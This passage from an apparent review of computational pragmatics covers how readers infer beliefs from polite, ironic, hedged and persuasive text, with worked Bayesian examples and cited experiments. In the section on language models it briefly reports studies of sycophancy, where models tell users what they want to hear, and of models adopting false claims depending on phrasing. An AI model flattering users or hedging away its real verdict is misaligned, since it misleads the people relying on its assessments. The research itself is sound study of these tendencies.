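Their model predicted a participant's exact rating 72% of the time for the close friend but only 43% of the time for the dreaded boss. For the boss, its predictions fitted worse than guessing the average rating every time. Participants also disagreed with one another more about the boss, since a frightened employee might say "amazing" about anything but might also mean it.

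Even the better figure measures only how well the model predicted participants' guesses, not how well anyone recovers an opinion. Sue is fictional and never tasted a cake, so those guesses cannot be right or wrong. If people are too suspicious of employees, a model that matched their guesses perfectly would have the same bias.

### Other reasons to be polite, and other places

Lumer and Buschmeier tried two ways of modeling the relationship. In one, Sue gives more weight to kindness when she speaks to her boss; in the other, that weight stays fixed and each extra heart is worth more. The two versions predicted almost the same answers and fit the data almost equally well, so we can't tell from the data whether Sue has different priorities with her boss or thinks her boss's feelings are more delicate.

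*How to handle the truth* (Fausto Carcassi and Michael Franke, 2023) models politeness as strategic truth-stretching. On a simple version, a polite writer describes the poem as somewhat better than she thinks it is. A reader who knew how far she stretches could correct for it by reading "good" as "okay". This correction would fail at the top of the scale, because there is no stronger word to stretch to and "amazing" has to cover both excellent poems and fairly good ones. On this account, as on that of Yoon and colleagues, high praise is the hardest remark to interpret.

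All these models assume that the writer knows what her reader would like to hear. That is reasonable when the reader is a poet or baker who wants praise, but less so in politics. Achimova, Franke and Butz (2025), in *The alignment model of indirect communication*, consider a speaker who is thrilled by an election result but calls it "interesting" because she doesn't yet know which side her listener is on. The vague word lets her retreat if they disagree. A writer who thought the result was a disaster would have the same reason to use it, so the word may be better evidence of caution than of political views.

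Some politeness may involve no such calculation. The main example in Terkourafi's *Reconfiguring the strategic/non-strategic binary in im/politeness research* (2023) is Japanese honorifics, the respectful forms a speaker uses to a superior. When she uses them as expected, they show that she knows her place in the situation, and listeners do not look for a particular intention behind them. An unexpected or missing honorific does seem to communicate something about her. Terkourafi proposes that speakers think, to varying degrees, about how their listeners will react. If so, a reader who treats every courteous phrase as calculated will find motives that were never there, and a departure from the writer's usual manners is better evidence than the manners themselves.

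Politeness norms vary between societies. Yoon and colleagues suggest that cultures may differ in how much weight people give to each goal and how much a better rating is worth to the person who receives it. They add that a group that prizes frankness could become steadily more critical, because in their model a speaker who wants to look informative is harsher than one who simply is informative. There is some evidence that standards differ even between speakers of the same language. In a study summarized by Florida Tech, 280 adults watched videos of different kinds of remark, and British participants rated well-meant lies as more polite than Americans did.

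Such differences matter because a reader has to start with an estimate of how common kindness is. If the book reviewer comes from a place where one reviewer in five is kind and the rest are frank, his "great" makes it 81% likely that he liked the book. If four in five are kind, the same word makes it only 57% likely. A reader who applied one place's habits to the other's reviews would badly misjudge how likely the reviewers were to have liked the books, and she couldn't detect her mistake from the word "great" alone.

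### Language models as polite writers

Researchers have begun to fit the same equations to text from language models. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the scenarios about poems and cakes and estimated the three weights and φ from their answers. Instructing a model to inform or to please shifted the estimates in the expected direction, and by more than the same instructions did in people. Without such instructions, versions that reasoned before answering projected more concern for information; their φ was about 0.2 higher.

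Murthy and colleagues also looked for a signature of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They predicted that sycophantic models would put high weight on appearing kind and low weight on informing or actually being kind, and they found this pattern in models instructed to make someone feel good. This is suggestive, but those models had been told to please. The signature would be more convincing if it also identified models that had become sycophantic through training, a test Murthy and colleagues suggest.

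They also followed two smaller open models through training on human or synthetic feedback. Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the choice of feedback. Calling these weights the models' values would overstate the result. On held-out answers, the fitted parameters had half the squared error of randomly drawn ones (0.03 against 0.06), a real but modest improvement. They had difficulty moving from multiple choice to free text because the smaller models could not produce alternative remarks that covered the full range of opinions.

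In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) asked 156 people and three language models to write, in their own words, what a speaker would say in the same kind of scenario. Only 42% of the 1,248 replies judged the work with an adjective, as the earlier experiments required, and only 35 of those replies used negation. "It wasn't terrible", the remark that gave the self-presentation term much of its support, therefore belongs to a type that made up less than 3% of the free-text replies.

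People have many other ways to be kind about a bad poem. *Polite Speech Generation in Humans and Language Models*, by Zhao and Hawkins, gives an example in which the speaker thinks the poem deserves no hearts and wants to be both honest and kind. One participant wrote, "You are talented. Put in more effort and it will be superb." A system that read this literally would record admiration for the poet. A careful reader would notice that the remark never praises the poem as it stands, but the RSA model cannot represent that omission unless somebody adds it to the list of remarks.

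Free text keeps some trace of the writer's opinion. Zhao and Hawkins showed evaluators a scenario that included the speaker's real rating, along with two replies, one written for that rating and one for a different rating. Evaluators preferred the matching reply about 71% of the time when people wrote both replies and 76% when a model did. Because the evaluators already knew the rating, these figures show that replies vary with the writer's opinion, but not how well a reader could infer that opinion from the reply alone.

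Evaluators also preferred the model's reply to the human one in 66% of direct comparisons. But the models' politeness differed somewhat from people's. As ratings of the work rose, people dropped the hedges and other distancing phrases that soften criticism, while the models kept more of them. The three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all date from 2024, and newer ones may differ.

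If a machine calls a reader's essay "pretty good, though perhaps a little long" and she interprets this as she would a colleague's comment, she may conclude that the machine rates her essay lower than it does. Zhao (2026) warns in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, a thesis that extends the study, that users may not know whether such hedging is a negative verdict or just politeness. The experiments did not test whether readers make this mistake.

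## Irony and sarcasm

Irony reverses a writer's opinion, whereas politeness usually blurs it. In *verbal irony*, the writer means the opposite of the words' apparent meaning, as when the pupil praised the teacher who had just lost the class's exam papers as the most gifted one ever. Situational irony instead involves events, and Giora and Attardo, in *Irony*, give the example of a rescuer who saves someone from drowning and discovers that the person is the rescuer's worst enemy.

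The pupil isn't lying, because the post works only if its readers know about the exam papers and don't believe the sentence. If the pupil had said the same thing to the head teacher to save the teacher's job, hoping to be believed, it would have been a lie. *Hyperbole* exaggerates in the direction of the truth, so a teacher who says she has a million essays to mark probably has a lot of them. *Parody* imitates someone else's writing, usually to mock it, and can run for pages without a sentence its author believes. Strictly, *sarcasm* is irony that criticizes someone, but researchers who build collections of sarcastic texts often use the word for all kinds of irony.

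### How a false statement can be informative

The basic RSA model cannot produce irony because its writer never says anything she believes is false. Grice thought that readers notice a blatant falsehood and conclude that the writer means the contrary. In *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, Kao and Goodman (2015) object that this doesn't explain how readers find the right meaning, or why a sensible person would say the opposite of the truth. They answer that a false statement can still carry true information about the writer's feelings.

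The idea came from earlier work on exaggeration. In *Nonliteral understanding of number words* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2014), a man says his kettle cost 10,000 dollars. The reader doesn't know whether he wants to convey the price or his opinion of it. Hardly any kettle costs that much, so he is unlikely to be reporting the price. But anyone who believed him would be sure he thought it too expensive, so the number is a good choice if he wants to convey that opinion. The reader concludes that the kettle cost less and that he feels overcharged.

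The model's predictions correlated at 0.968 with the prices that 120 people inferred from such remarks, after the researchers had fitted two parameters to the same data. They then told another 160 people both the real price and the stated one. These participants thought the buyer was more likely to feel overcharged when he exaggerated a price than when he stated it accurately. A reader may therefore learn more about the buyer's opinion from an exaggerated price than from an accurate one.

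Irony is harder to interpret, because an ironic "lovely" suggests that the writer is pleased when they aren't. Kao and Goodman built a model of how a reader interprets such remarks. When the model included only whether the speaker was pleased or displeased, it interpreted "The weather is terrible" literally, even on a beautiful day. It interpreted the remark as ironic once they added *arousal*, the intensity of a feeling. Anger and excitement are both intense, so a word that suggests the opposite of what a speaker feels can still convey how strongly they feel it.

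Let s be Ann's opinion of the weather, a her feeling about it, and g the part of this that she wants to convey. Her utility is

U(u; s, a, g) = ln L(g(s, a) | u),

where L is the probability that a literal reader would give to the true value of that part. If she only wants to show how strongly she feels, it costs her nothing to mislead the literal reader about the weather. The pragmatic reader considers every goal she might have:

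R(s, a | u) ∝ P(s) × P(a | s) × Σ P(g) × W(u | s, a, g).

Suppose Ann can call the weather "awful", "ordinary" or "lovely". People feel strongly about awful or lovely weather 80% of the time and about ordinary weather 20% of the time. She is equally likely to want to report her opinion or to show how strongly she feels, and α is 1. If she wants to report her opinion, she says "lovely" only when she means it. If she wants to show a strong feeling, "lovely" and "awful" work equally well, and she uses each with probability 0.44.

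The table gives the reader's conclusions when Ann says "What lovely weather". Before she speaks, a reader who knows there is a storm assumes a 90% chance that she finds the weather awful, 9% that she finds it ordinary and 1% that she finds it lovely. In sunshine, the figures for awful and lovely are swapped. A reader who knows nothing about the weather gives each opinion a one-third chance.

| What the reader can see | Ann finds it awful | Ann finds it ordinary | Ann finds it lovely |
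|---|---|---|---|
| A storm | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Nothing | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Sunshine | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

In the storm, the remark hardly changes what the reader believes Ann's opinion to be, but it raises the probability that she feels strongly from 0.75 to 0.88. The reader can tell from the storm whether her feeling is positive or negative, and uses her choice of word to judge how strong it is. Ann also has to know that her reader can see the storm, because otherwise she would expect the reader to take the remark literally.

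### How well the irony model fits

Kao and Goodman tested the model with photographs of three sunny scenes, three cloudy ones and three with rain or snow. To provide the model's priors, 49 people judged how someone looking out at each scene would rate the weather and feel about it. Another 59 people then saw the same scenes and read that Ann, standing at the window with a friend, had called the weather "terrible", "bad", "ok", "good" or "amazing". They judged whether she was being ironic, what she really thought of the weather and how she felt. On a scale from 0 to 1, "terrible" got an average irony rating of 0.90 for one sunny scene and 0.15 for a scene with rain or snow.

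The model's predictions correlated with these judgements at 0.86 for Ann's opinion, 0.96 for whether she was pleased and 0.66 for how strongly she felt. These correlations are close to the highest the noise in the data allowed, although the model had three free parameters. However, a model that ignored Ann's words and used only the photograph reached 0.79, 0.84 and 0.49, so most of the success in inferring her opinion came from the photograph. As in the politeness experiments, the figures measure only agreement with other readers.

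The data also don't show why the speaker was being ironic. *(RSA)^2* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025) models a reader who considers only whether a remark is literal or ironic, not the speaker's motives. On the same weather data, its average error was 0.123, against 0.128 for the model that includes the speaker's feelings. This is a weak test of which model is better, because *(RSA)^2* used participants' own irony ratings and a component trained on part of the data. But it does show that a reader can work out what an ironic speaker thinks without knowing what she wanted. In the paper's example, a teacher calls a pupil who has failed an entrance exam "really sharp". The teacher may be frustrated, trying to amuse the principal, or just talking as teachers at that school do.

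### When the situation is missing

A corpus often keeps a sarcastic remark but loses the context that shows it is sarcastic. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) includes a tweet thanking an author for being "so entertaining" at a book signing and adding, "You did not disappoint!" A delighted fan could have written the same words, but the writer later explained that the author had berated her in front of the audience, accusing her of lying about having a flight to catch. Another tweet, about a gambler who "still made 5 grand", sounds like congratulation until its writer explains that the gambler had cashed out early and missed 295,000. Cheng and Cotterell measure this loss of context.

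A reader who doesn't know the situation has to rely on how common each opinion is. This works well for storms, which few people enjoy, but fails for opinions that most people find absurd and some sincerely hold. *Poe's law*, named after Nathan Poe, who stated it in a 2005 forum argument about creationism, says that a parody of an extreme view will fool somebody unless it carries an obvious sign of humour. Another of Oprea and Magdy's contributors wrote that "theyve been faking the moon landings for years", to mock people who believe it. Suppose one user in fifty believes this, another one in fifty mocks the belief, and both groups write that sentence equally often. The probability that a given copy is sincere is then one half, and reading it more carefully doesn't change that.

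Some writers want readers to be unsure whether they are joking. A man who posts that supporters of a rival party should lose the vote may hope that friends who agree will take him seriously, but still want to be able to tell his employer that he was joking. He therefore leaves out a winking emoji, which would mark the post as a joke, and a reasoned argument, which would make it look serious. He can then wait to see how people react before saying he was joking. By then, the claim is weak evidence of what he meant, because he gains from being believed. He may also not have decided whether he meant it, in which case there is no single intended meaning to recover.

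Irony may distort inferences about values less than inferences about beliefs. Kao and Goodman note that speakers often use it to point to a positive norm that someone has violated, a use their model doesn't cover. A system that took the book-signing tweet literally would wrongly infer that its writer enjoyed meeting this author, but it would still be right that she likes authors to be pleasant to their readers. When the writer is mocking the value itself, a literal reading gets the value wrong too. If someone responded to news of a factory closure with "Won't somebody think of the shareholders?", the system would conclude that they were worried about shareholders.

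### Asking writers what they meant

Researchers distinguish *intended sarcasm*, which the writer meant, from *perceived sarcasm*, which a reader finds in the text. Most datasets measure perceived sarcasm or rely on a proxy for intended sarcasm. Some label a post sarcastic if it has a tag such as "#sarcasm" or, on Reddit, "/s". According to *A Survey on Automated Sarcasm Detection on Twitter* (2022), not all Reddit users follow the convention, so datasets built on it count some sarcastic posts as sincere. A tag can also name the post's topic, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!" In one older dataset, annotators who saw tweets with the tags removed judged 58% of the tagged ones not sarcastic.

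Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users to submit one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own, explain why the first was sarcastic and rephrase it plainly. After checks, the collection held 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets, none with the usual sarcasm tags. Three other people then labelled part of the collection by majority vote. They missed 30% of the tweets that the writers had meant sarcastically, and 45% of the tweets they labelled sarcastic were sincere, which gave an F1 score of 0.616.

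The best classifier scored 0.364, although the same program had scored 0.874 on tweets labelled by hashtag. Labelling every tweet sarcastic would have scored about 0.3. Some of the drop may be due to the smaller training set and the lower share of sarcastic tweets, but it also suggests that the classifiers had learned to recognize the kind of sarcasm people tag.

*SemEval-2022 Task 6* (Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues, 2022) describes a shared task in which 43 teams tried to detect intended sarcasm in English. The best team scored 0.605, and a standard language-model baseline scored 0.348. In a separate test, programs received a sarcastic text and its writer's plain rephrasing and had to identify the sarcastic one. The best program was right 87% of the time. Having the writer's alternative wording for comparison seems to help a great deal.

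The 2022 scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because contributors wrote the sarcastic test texts on request. Abu Farha and colleagues suspect that this produces clearer signs of sarcasm. They also judged that many of the Arabic texts contributors had submitted as sarcastic were not truly so, and hired native speakers to check them. This brings back some of the outside judgement that the method was meant to avoid.

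Language models did not solve the problem at first. *SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on a sample of the 2022 texts. The model scored 0.398 with no examples and 0.523 with two. With two examples, it found 90% of the intended sarcasm, but 63% of the texts it flagged were sincere. GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, and it is unclear how well the models of 2025 and 2026 would do on the same texts. *SEVADE* (2025) tested GPT-5, but on four other collections, which do not rely on writers' own accounts of what they meant. Current models are probably much better at spotting an ironic tone, but they still could not tell from the tweet alone what had happened at the book signing.

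Teaching a model to look for irony can also make it worse at interpreting sincere remarks. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues gave small open models 50 short scenes that described a situation and ended in a remark, half of them ironic and half sincere. A normal reading gave the correct meaning an average probability of 0.48 for the ironic remarks and 0.95 for the sincere ones. The best version that first judged whether the speaker was being ironic gave it about 0.93 for the ironic remarks and 0.77 for the sincere ones. If only one remark in twenty were ironic, the normal reading would average about 0.93 and the version that first checked for irony about 0.78.

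## Hedging

A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens a writer's commitment to a claim or makes it vaguer. Suppose a toxicologist feeds a food dye to rats and ends her report with "this may suggest some harm". "May" lowers the stated probability of harm, "suggest" makes the evidence sound indirect, and "some" leaves the size of the harm open. A sentence this cautious is almost never false, so a reader who wants to know what she believes has to ask why she hedged.

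She may be unsure. If four of her twenty treated rats developed tumours, against two of twenty untreated ones, the dye could well be harmless, and the sentence matches her belief. Or she may be being courteous, in which case her belief is stronger than her words. She may think the dye plainly dangerous but want to spare the feelings of its inventor, who may work down the corridor, as Ann spared Bob's by telling him that his poem "wasn't terrible".

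A writer may also hedge to protect herself against being proved wrong. *A Computational Pragmatics for Weaseling* (Vignero, 2019) borrows an example from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which a forecaster says there is a "distinct possibility" of some event. If the event happens, he can point out that he said it could, and if it doesn't, he can say he only called it a possibility. His wording reveals little about the probability he has in mind, though it suggests that he expects somebody to check his forecast.

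The toxicologist might also write the same sentence out of convention. If nearly every paper in her journal uses "may suggest" in its conclusion, the phrase mostly shows that she knows how to write for the journal. A reader would learn more if she left out "may", because few of her colleagues would dare to.

Or she may be vague on purpose. If the dye's manufacturer pays her, she may know that the dye is harmful and want a sentence that no regulator could call false and no shopper would worry about. Someone working for a rival manufacturer could use the same sentence to start a rumour without any evidence of harm. Vignero calls this *weaseling*, which means misrepresenting one's beliefs through vague language. Readers can correct for it only if they know who she works for. A writer whose employer has ordered her to call the dye safe might choose the same sentence because it is the strongest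 warning she can get away with, and readers tend to interpret equivocation under orders as dissent.

### From words to probabilities

Researchers who model hedges have mostly studied real uncertainty, because an experimenter can control it. They usually give each probability word a *threshold*. "It will probably rain" is true if the probability of rain is above the threshold for "probably". As with "some of the policies", the pragmatic reader infers from "probably" that the writer could not make the stronger claim that rain is certain.

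*Complex probability expressions & higher-order uncertainty* (Herbstritt and Franke, 2018) estimated these thresholds with a guessing game. An urn holds ten balls, some red and some blue. A sender draws a few, counts the red ones, puts them all back, and completes the message "The next ball will … be red" with "certainly", "probably", "possibly", "probably not" or "certainly not". A receiver uses the message to guess what is in the urn. In one experiment 89 people played the sender, and in another 145 played the receiver.

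The writer in the basic RSA model says only what she is certain of, so after seeing three red balls in a sample of four she could never say "probably". Herbstritt and Franke instead score a message by how close it brings a literal reader's beliefs to the sender's own:

U(u) = −(1/√2) × √Σ(√B(s) − √L(s | u))²

B(s) is the sender's probability that there are s red balls, L(s | u) is a literal reader's probability of the same after reading message u, and the sum is over every possible s. The utility is 0 when the two sets of beliefs match and −1 when they do not overlap, so a message that is only roughly right can be worth sending.

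The fitted thresholds were about 0.25 for "possibly", 0.55 for "probably" and 0.95 for "certainly". People also chose different words for the same proportion of red balls, depending on how many balls they had seen. Those who had seen three red balls out of four were almost equally split between "probably" and "possibly", whereas those who had seen six out of eight reliably chose "probably". The toxicologist's "may" could therefore reflect a small number of rats, even if most of them fell ill.

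Receivers picked up some of this. In a further experiment, 150 receivers read messages that included stacked hedges such as "it might be likely that the next ball will be red". On average, people who read "might be likely" guessed that the urn held 5.4 red balls and that the sender had drawn 5.5 balls, compared with 7.1 and 6.5 for "certainly likely". The stacked hedge lowered their estimate of the chance of red and also their estimate of the sender's evidence, though the latter fell by only about one ball.

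The model's predictions for the simple messages correlated with senders' choices at 0.86 and with receivers' guesses about the urn at 0.74. Its predictions were generally a little more cautious than the participants' responses. These are good results for a cooperative game with five messages, in which nobody gained by misleading anyone, but they cover only the first of the five reasons the toxicologist might have for hedging.

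### Learning how a particular writer hedges

Assigning each word a single threshold is also too simple, because people use the words differently. Schuster and Degen, in *I know what you’re probably going to say*, illustrate this with imaginary speakers. One uses "probably" for chances between 60% and 90%, and "almost certainly" for anything higher. Another uses "probably" for chances between 75% and 95%. If he disliked "almost certainly" and avoided it, his "probably" would cover everything from 75% to 100%. A journal that discourages strong claims has the same effect on its authors, so their hedges no longer show that they are less than certain.

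Schuster and Degen tested whether people adjust to such habits by showing them a machine full of blue and orange gumballs and a child who wants one colour but is too short to see the machine. An adult tells the child "You might get a blue one" or "You'll probably get a blue one". Participants divided 100 points between the remarks according to how likely they thought the adult was to make each. Their expectations differed from the start. One participant expected "probably" only when more than three-quarters of the gumballs were the right colour, and another expected it as soon as more than half were.

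Another 80 people watched 20 short videos of either a cautious or a confident speaker. When 60% of the gumballs were the right colour, the cautious speaker said "might" and the confident one said "probably". Afterwards, participants expected the speaker to keep using the words in the same way, including for proportions the videos had not shown. The effect also appeared in a second version in which both speakers said "might" and "probably" equally often, so people were not merely learning which word a speaker preferred. In a last experiment, watching a speaker also changed how people interpreted the words. According to the model, "probably" should suggest a higher chance when it comes from the cautious speaker.

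Twenty examples were enough, which is encouraging for anyone reading a writer with a long record. But the participants learned what the speaker meant by "probably" because they could see the gumballs and knew the true proportion each time he said it. A reader can do something similar with a weather forecaster by counting how often it rains after she writes "probably", if she judges the weather well. There is no such record of the toxicologist's private opinion of the dye. Schuster and Degen also note that each participant met only one speaker, so people may have been adapting to the experiment in general.

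Readers who can't tell how much confidence a writer's hedges express interpret them according to their own habits. Assad (2026), in *What do you mean by ‘Likely’*, argues that this can make groups polarize or settle on false beliefs even when their members are rational. A speaker who says "likely" might be 60% or 90% sure, and listeners who interpret the word differently get different evidence from the same sentence.

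### "Likely" from a source with something to gain

Honest speakers differ in what they mean by "likely", but a reader also has to allow for a speaker who wants her to believe it. Vignero offers a way to do so, with a homely example. Someone who wants to skip a meeting could say that he isn't coming, which invites the question why, or say that he is, which means breaking his word. "I might come" avoids both. Vignero models such a speaker by adapting the politeness model of Yoon and colleagues:

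U = β × U_inform + (1 − β) × U_self

U_inform measures how well the words convey what the writer believes, U_self is what he gains by using them, and β is his honesty, from 0 to 1. A reader who knows β and U_self can use Bayes' rule to infer from the words what the writer believes. Vignero intends the model as an idealized tool for thinking about such exchanges and does not test it on people.

Suppose a source privately puts the chance that the dye is harmful at 20%, 50% or 80%, and the reader considers these three estimates equally probable. The source can call harm "unlikely", "possible" or "likely". A literal reader who sees "likely" gives the three estimates probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. For "unlikely" the order is reversed, and for "possible" the probabilities are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. The rationality parameter α is 1. An independent laboratory wants only to inform, so its β is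 1. A company that sells a rival dye has a β of 0.5 and gains 4 units of utility by writing "likely" but none from the other words.

| Source's real estimate | Chance the laboratory writes "likely" | Probability once it has | Chance the company writes "likely" | Probability once it has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

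If the reader trusts both sources' judgement and starts with a 50% estimate of the chance of harm, the laboratory's "likely" should raise her estimate to about 71%, and the company's only to 55%. If the company writes "possible", which doesn't help its sales, her estimate should fall to 43%, although the same word from the laboratory would leave it at 50%.

The formula also applies to a forecaster who wants to be safe whatever happens. If his β is 0.5 and he gains the 4 units by writing "possible", he will write it more than three-quarters of the time, regardless of his real estimate. Reading it therefore raises the probability that his real estimate is 50% only from 0.33 to 0.36, whereas the laboratory's "possible" would raise it to 0.58.

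The word "likely" reveals neither β nor the size of the gain, so the reader has to get both from somewhere else. More text would not help, even if a researcher had unlimited reports from the company and knew its real estimate each time. A company that had a β of 0.8, chose its words less carefully (an α of 0.625) and stood to gain 16 units would write exactly the same reports. The researcher could therefore predict every word the company used and still not know how much it cares about honesty.

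### Who is committed to what

Writers can also hedge by attributing a claim to someone else. "Some experts say the dye causes tumours" is true whether two experts in a field of a thousand say so or nearly all of them do. A reader can infer from "some" that the writer could not honestly have written "most", but that inference is about the experts' opinions, and the writer may agree or disagree with them.

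*Epistemic stance detection* is the task of marking who in a text is committed to which claim, and how strongly. In *Examining Political Rhetoric with Epistemic Stance Detection*, Gupta, Blodgett and colleagues (2022) trained a program that pairs every source in a sentence, including the author, with every event the sentence mentions. It labels each pair by whether the source presents the event as certain, probable, possible or certainly false, stays uncommitted, or takes no stance. In the sentence about tumours, the author is certain that the experts said something but uncommitted about whether the dye causes tumours, while the experts are certain that it does. A list of hedge words would miss much of this, because people also hedge with questions and if-clauses.

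The program learned from news articles labelled by a small group of trained experts. It is least reliable on hedges, with an F1 score of 0.63 for "possible" and 0.51 for "probable", compared with 0.91 for events that a source presents as certain and 0.85 for uncommitted sources. The categories themselves may cause some of the difficulty. When Gupta and colleagues tried collecting labels from ordinary online workers, those labels were very different from the experts'.

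They then ran the program on 370 American political books to see whose beliefs the authors mention. Among the most widely cited sources, left-wing authors leaned towards economists and scientists, and right-wing authors towards the nation's founders and the media. Many of the people whom one side cited much more than the other were opponents whom the authors quoted in order to attack. A system that learned values from these books without separating an author's own views from those of the people cited would credit authors with views they were arguing against.

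Separating the sources still doesn't reveal what the author believes. Political scientists describe *footing shift*, in which a speaker presents her own view as someone else's. A columnist who is sure that the dye is dangerous can write "many parents fear that it causes tumours", and the program would be right to mark her as uncommitted. It would also be right to mark a lawyer as certain of every claim in her brief, whatever she believes. The stances it records for other sources are even further from those sources' beliefs, because the author decides how to portray them. When a right-wing author and Barack Obama each explain what the founders thought, the program records both versions as the founders' commitments.

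### How language models respond to a hedged belief

A language model that ignored these distinctions would treat "London might be the capital of France" like a plain assertion. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording matters. They put 3,462 false claims into 19 forms each, including plain assertion, presupposition ("Did the Queen cheer because London is the capital of France?"), a hedge with "might", and attribution to a brother, a reference book or hearsay. After each statement, they asked the model whether Paris was the capital and whether London was. They counted the model as following the statement if it said no to Paris and yes to London, and they included only facts that the model had got right without the statement.

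When phrasings were ranked by how often 16 open models followed them, "might" and "my brother believes" ranked significantly lower than chance would predict. "According to the World Factbook" ranked significantly higher, as did a formal tone, talking to the model as if it were a child, and commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France". Plain assertion, presupposition and "I've heard that" did not differ significantly from chance. The models gave less weight to some hedges and attributions, as a sensible reader would, but did not significantly discount hearsay or sarcasm ("Oh sure, everyone knows London is the capital of France").

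All the models had 30 billion parameters or fewer. In two of the three model families, the larger versions followed false statements less often, so today's leading models may also follow them less. The measure also doesn't separate being persuaded from accepting a premise. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was among the forms that models followed most, but a model that answers as if London were the capital may only be accepting the user's premise. More importantly for inferring a writer's beliefs, Du and colleagues asked the models about France, not about the user, so a model that answers "Paris" may or may not have detected that the person who wrote "might" was unsure.

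## Persuasion and the choice of what to mention

A writer who wants to persuade decides what to mention as well as how firmly to state it. Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a bypass, and the local paper prints three letters in favour. The first writer lies, citing a survey he invented in which bypasses always cut traffic. The second owns land along the route. He truthfully reports that traffic fell in two nearby towns after they built bypasses, but leaves out five where it didn't. The third has read whatever he could find, thinks the bypass would work, and gives the reasons that convinced him.

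Only the first letter contains a false statement, so checking the facts will not separate the other two. Checking for omissions may not either, because the third writer has 200 words and will naturally use them for his best evidence, which may well be the same two towns. But if he had thought the bypass would fail, he would have written a different letter or none, while the landowner would still have written the same letter. A reader cannot observe this difference, because he sees only the letters the two men did write.

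### What advocacy gives away

Each of the three letters makes it nearly certain that its writer wants people to support the bypass, but is much weaker evidence that he thinks it would cut traffic. Suppose half the residents think it would, and 30% own land along the route that would gain value, independently of their views on traffic. Residents want the bypass if they think it would cut traffic, own such land, or both. Only those who want it write in favour, and landowners are four times as likely to write as other supporters. A reader of one letter can then be sure that the writer wants the bypass, but the probability that he thinks it would cut traffic rises only from 0.50 to 0.61, while the probability that he owns land along the route rises from 0.30 to 0.77.

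His reason for wanting the bypass is even harder to recover. In this example, 39% of the letters come from people who both own land and think traffic would fall, and either fact could have moved them to write. A reader cannot tell which from the arguments in the letter, because an advocate picks arguments he expects to persuade his readers. He might write to parents about asthma and to shopkeepers about delivery times. A system that learned values from his letters would mostly learn what he thinks parents and shopkeepers care about.

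### Weak arguments that backfire

A reader can learn more from how good an advocate's evidence is than from the side he takes. In Vignero's model of hedging, a source with something to gain earned a reward for particular words, such as "likely". Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, instead reward the writer for the belief his words produce. Let w be the true state, w* the state he wants the reader to believe in, and L the probability that a literal reader would give to a state. The utility of a statement u is

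U(u; w, w*) = ln L(w | u) + b × ln L(w* | u),

where b is the strength of his wish to persuade. When b is 0, this is the basic RSA model. As b grows he cares more about moving the reader towards w*, although the first term still keeps him from saying what is false. The pragmatic reader allows for b and w* when she works back from his words to the true state.

In this model, a weak argument can lower the reader's belief in the claim it supports. Barnett and colleagues give the example of a prosecutor who calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence. If the defendant were guilty, the prosecutor would probably have stronger evidence and would lead with it. A juror who expects this should become less sure of guilt after hearing the witness, even though the testimony points slightly towards guilt.

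Barnett and colleagues tested the idea with a game called the Stick Contest. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, and a judge who cannot see them has to decide whether their average length is more or less than five inches. One contestant earns a reward if the judge decides "longer" and the other if she decides "shorter", and the judge knows which is which. Each contestant shows her one stick, and she sees its exact length. Neither can lie, so they can influence her only by choosing which stick to show.

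The effect of that choice is easy to calculate if each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches from one to nine. Before she sees a stick, the judge should give "longer" a probability of 0.47, which is below one half because the average is sometimes exactly five. The table lists what she should conclude from the stick the "longer" contestant shows her.

| Stick shown | Probability of "longer" if he picked it at random | Probability of "longer" if he always shows his longest |
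|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| 7 inches | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 8 inches | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 9 inches | 0.74 | 0.69 |

A six-inch stick is above the midpoint, so it is mild evidence for "longer" when a neutral source shows it. But if a contestant who always shows his longest stick shows a six-inch one, none of the other four exceeds six inches, so the average is almost certainly not above five.

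In the experiment, 723 people first took the contestants' point of view. They saw sticks of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and said which one each contestant would show. Two-thirds of them (485 people) expected the strongest evidence. Everyone then acted as judge. When the first stick was weak evidence, those who had expected the strongest counted it against the contestant's claim, rating the claim 34.7 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. Those who had expected something weaker stayed neutral, with an average of 50.1. The first group's average was still far above the 0.03 in the table, which is sensible if they thought contestants tended to show their longest stick but didn't always do so.

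The comparison between models is less convincing than this difference between groups. The best version of the persuasion model, which used people's answers as contestants to predict their answers as judges, scored −16.4 on a measure where lower is better. A model without any social reasoning, which assumes that people treat evidence as negative if it falls below some minimum strength, scored −13.3. The standard error on each score was about 9, so the persuasion model's lead is small. But the other model does not explain why people's guesses about contestants predicted their own verdicts.

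Barnett and colleagues did not manipulate what people expected, so some other difference between the groups, such as attentiveness, could explain part of the result. They used attention checks to reduce this risk. Participants also always played the contestants before the judge, which may have prompted them to think about strategy rather than take the stick at face value.

### An explanation without an advocate

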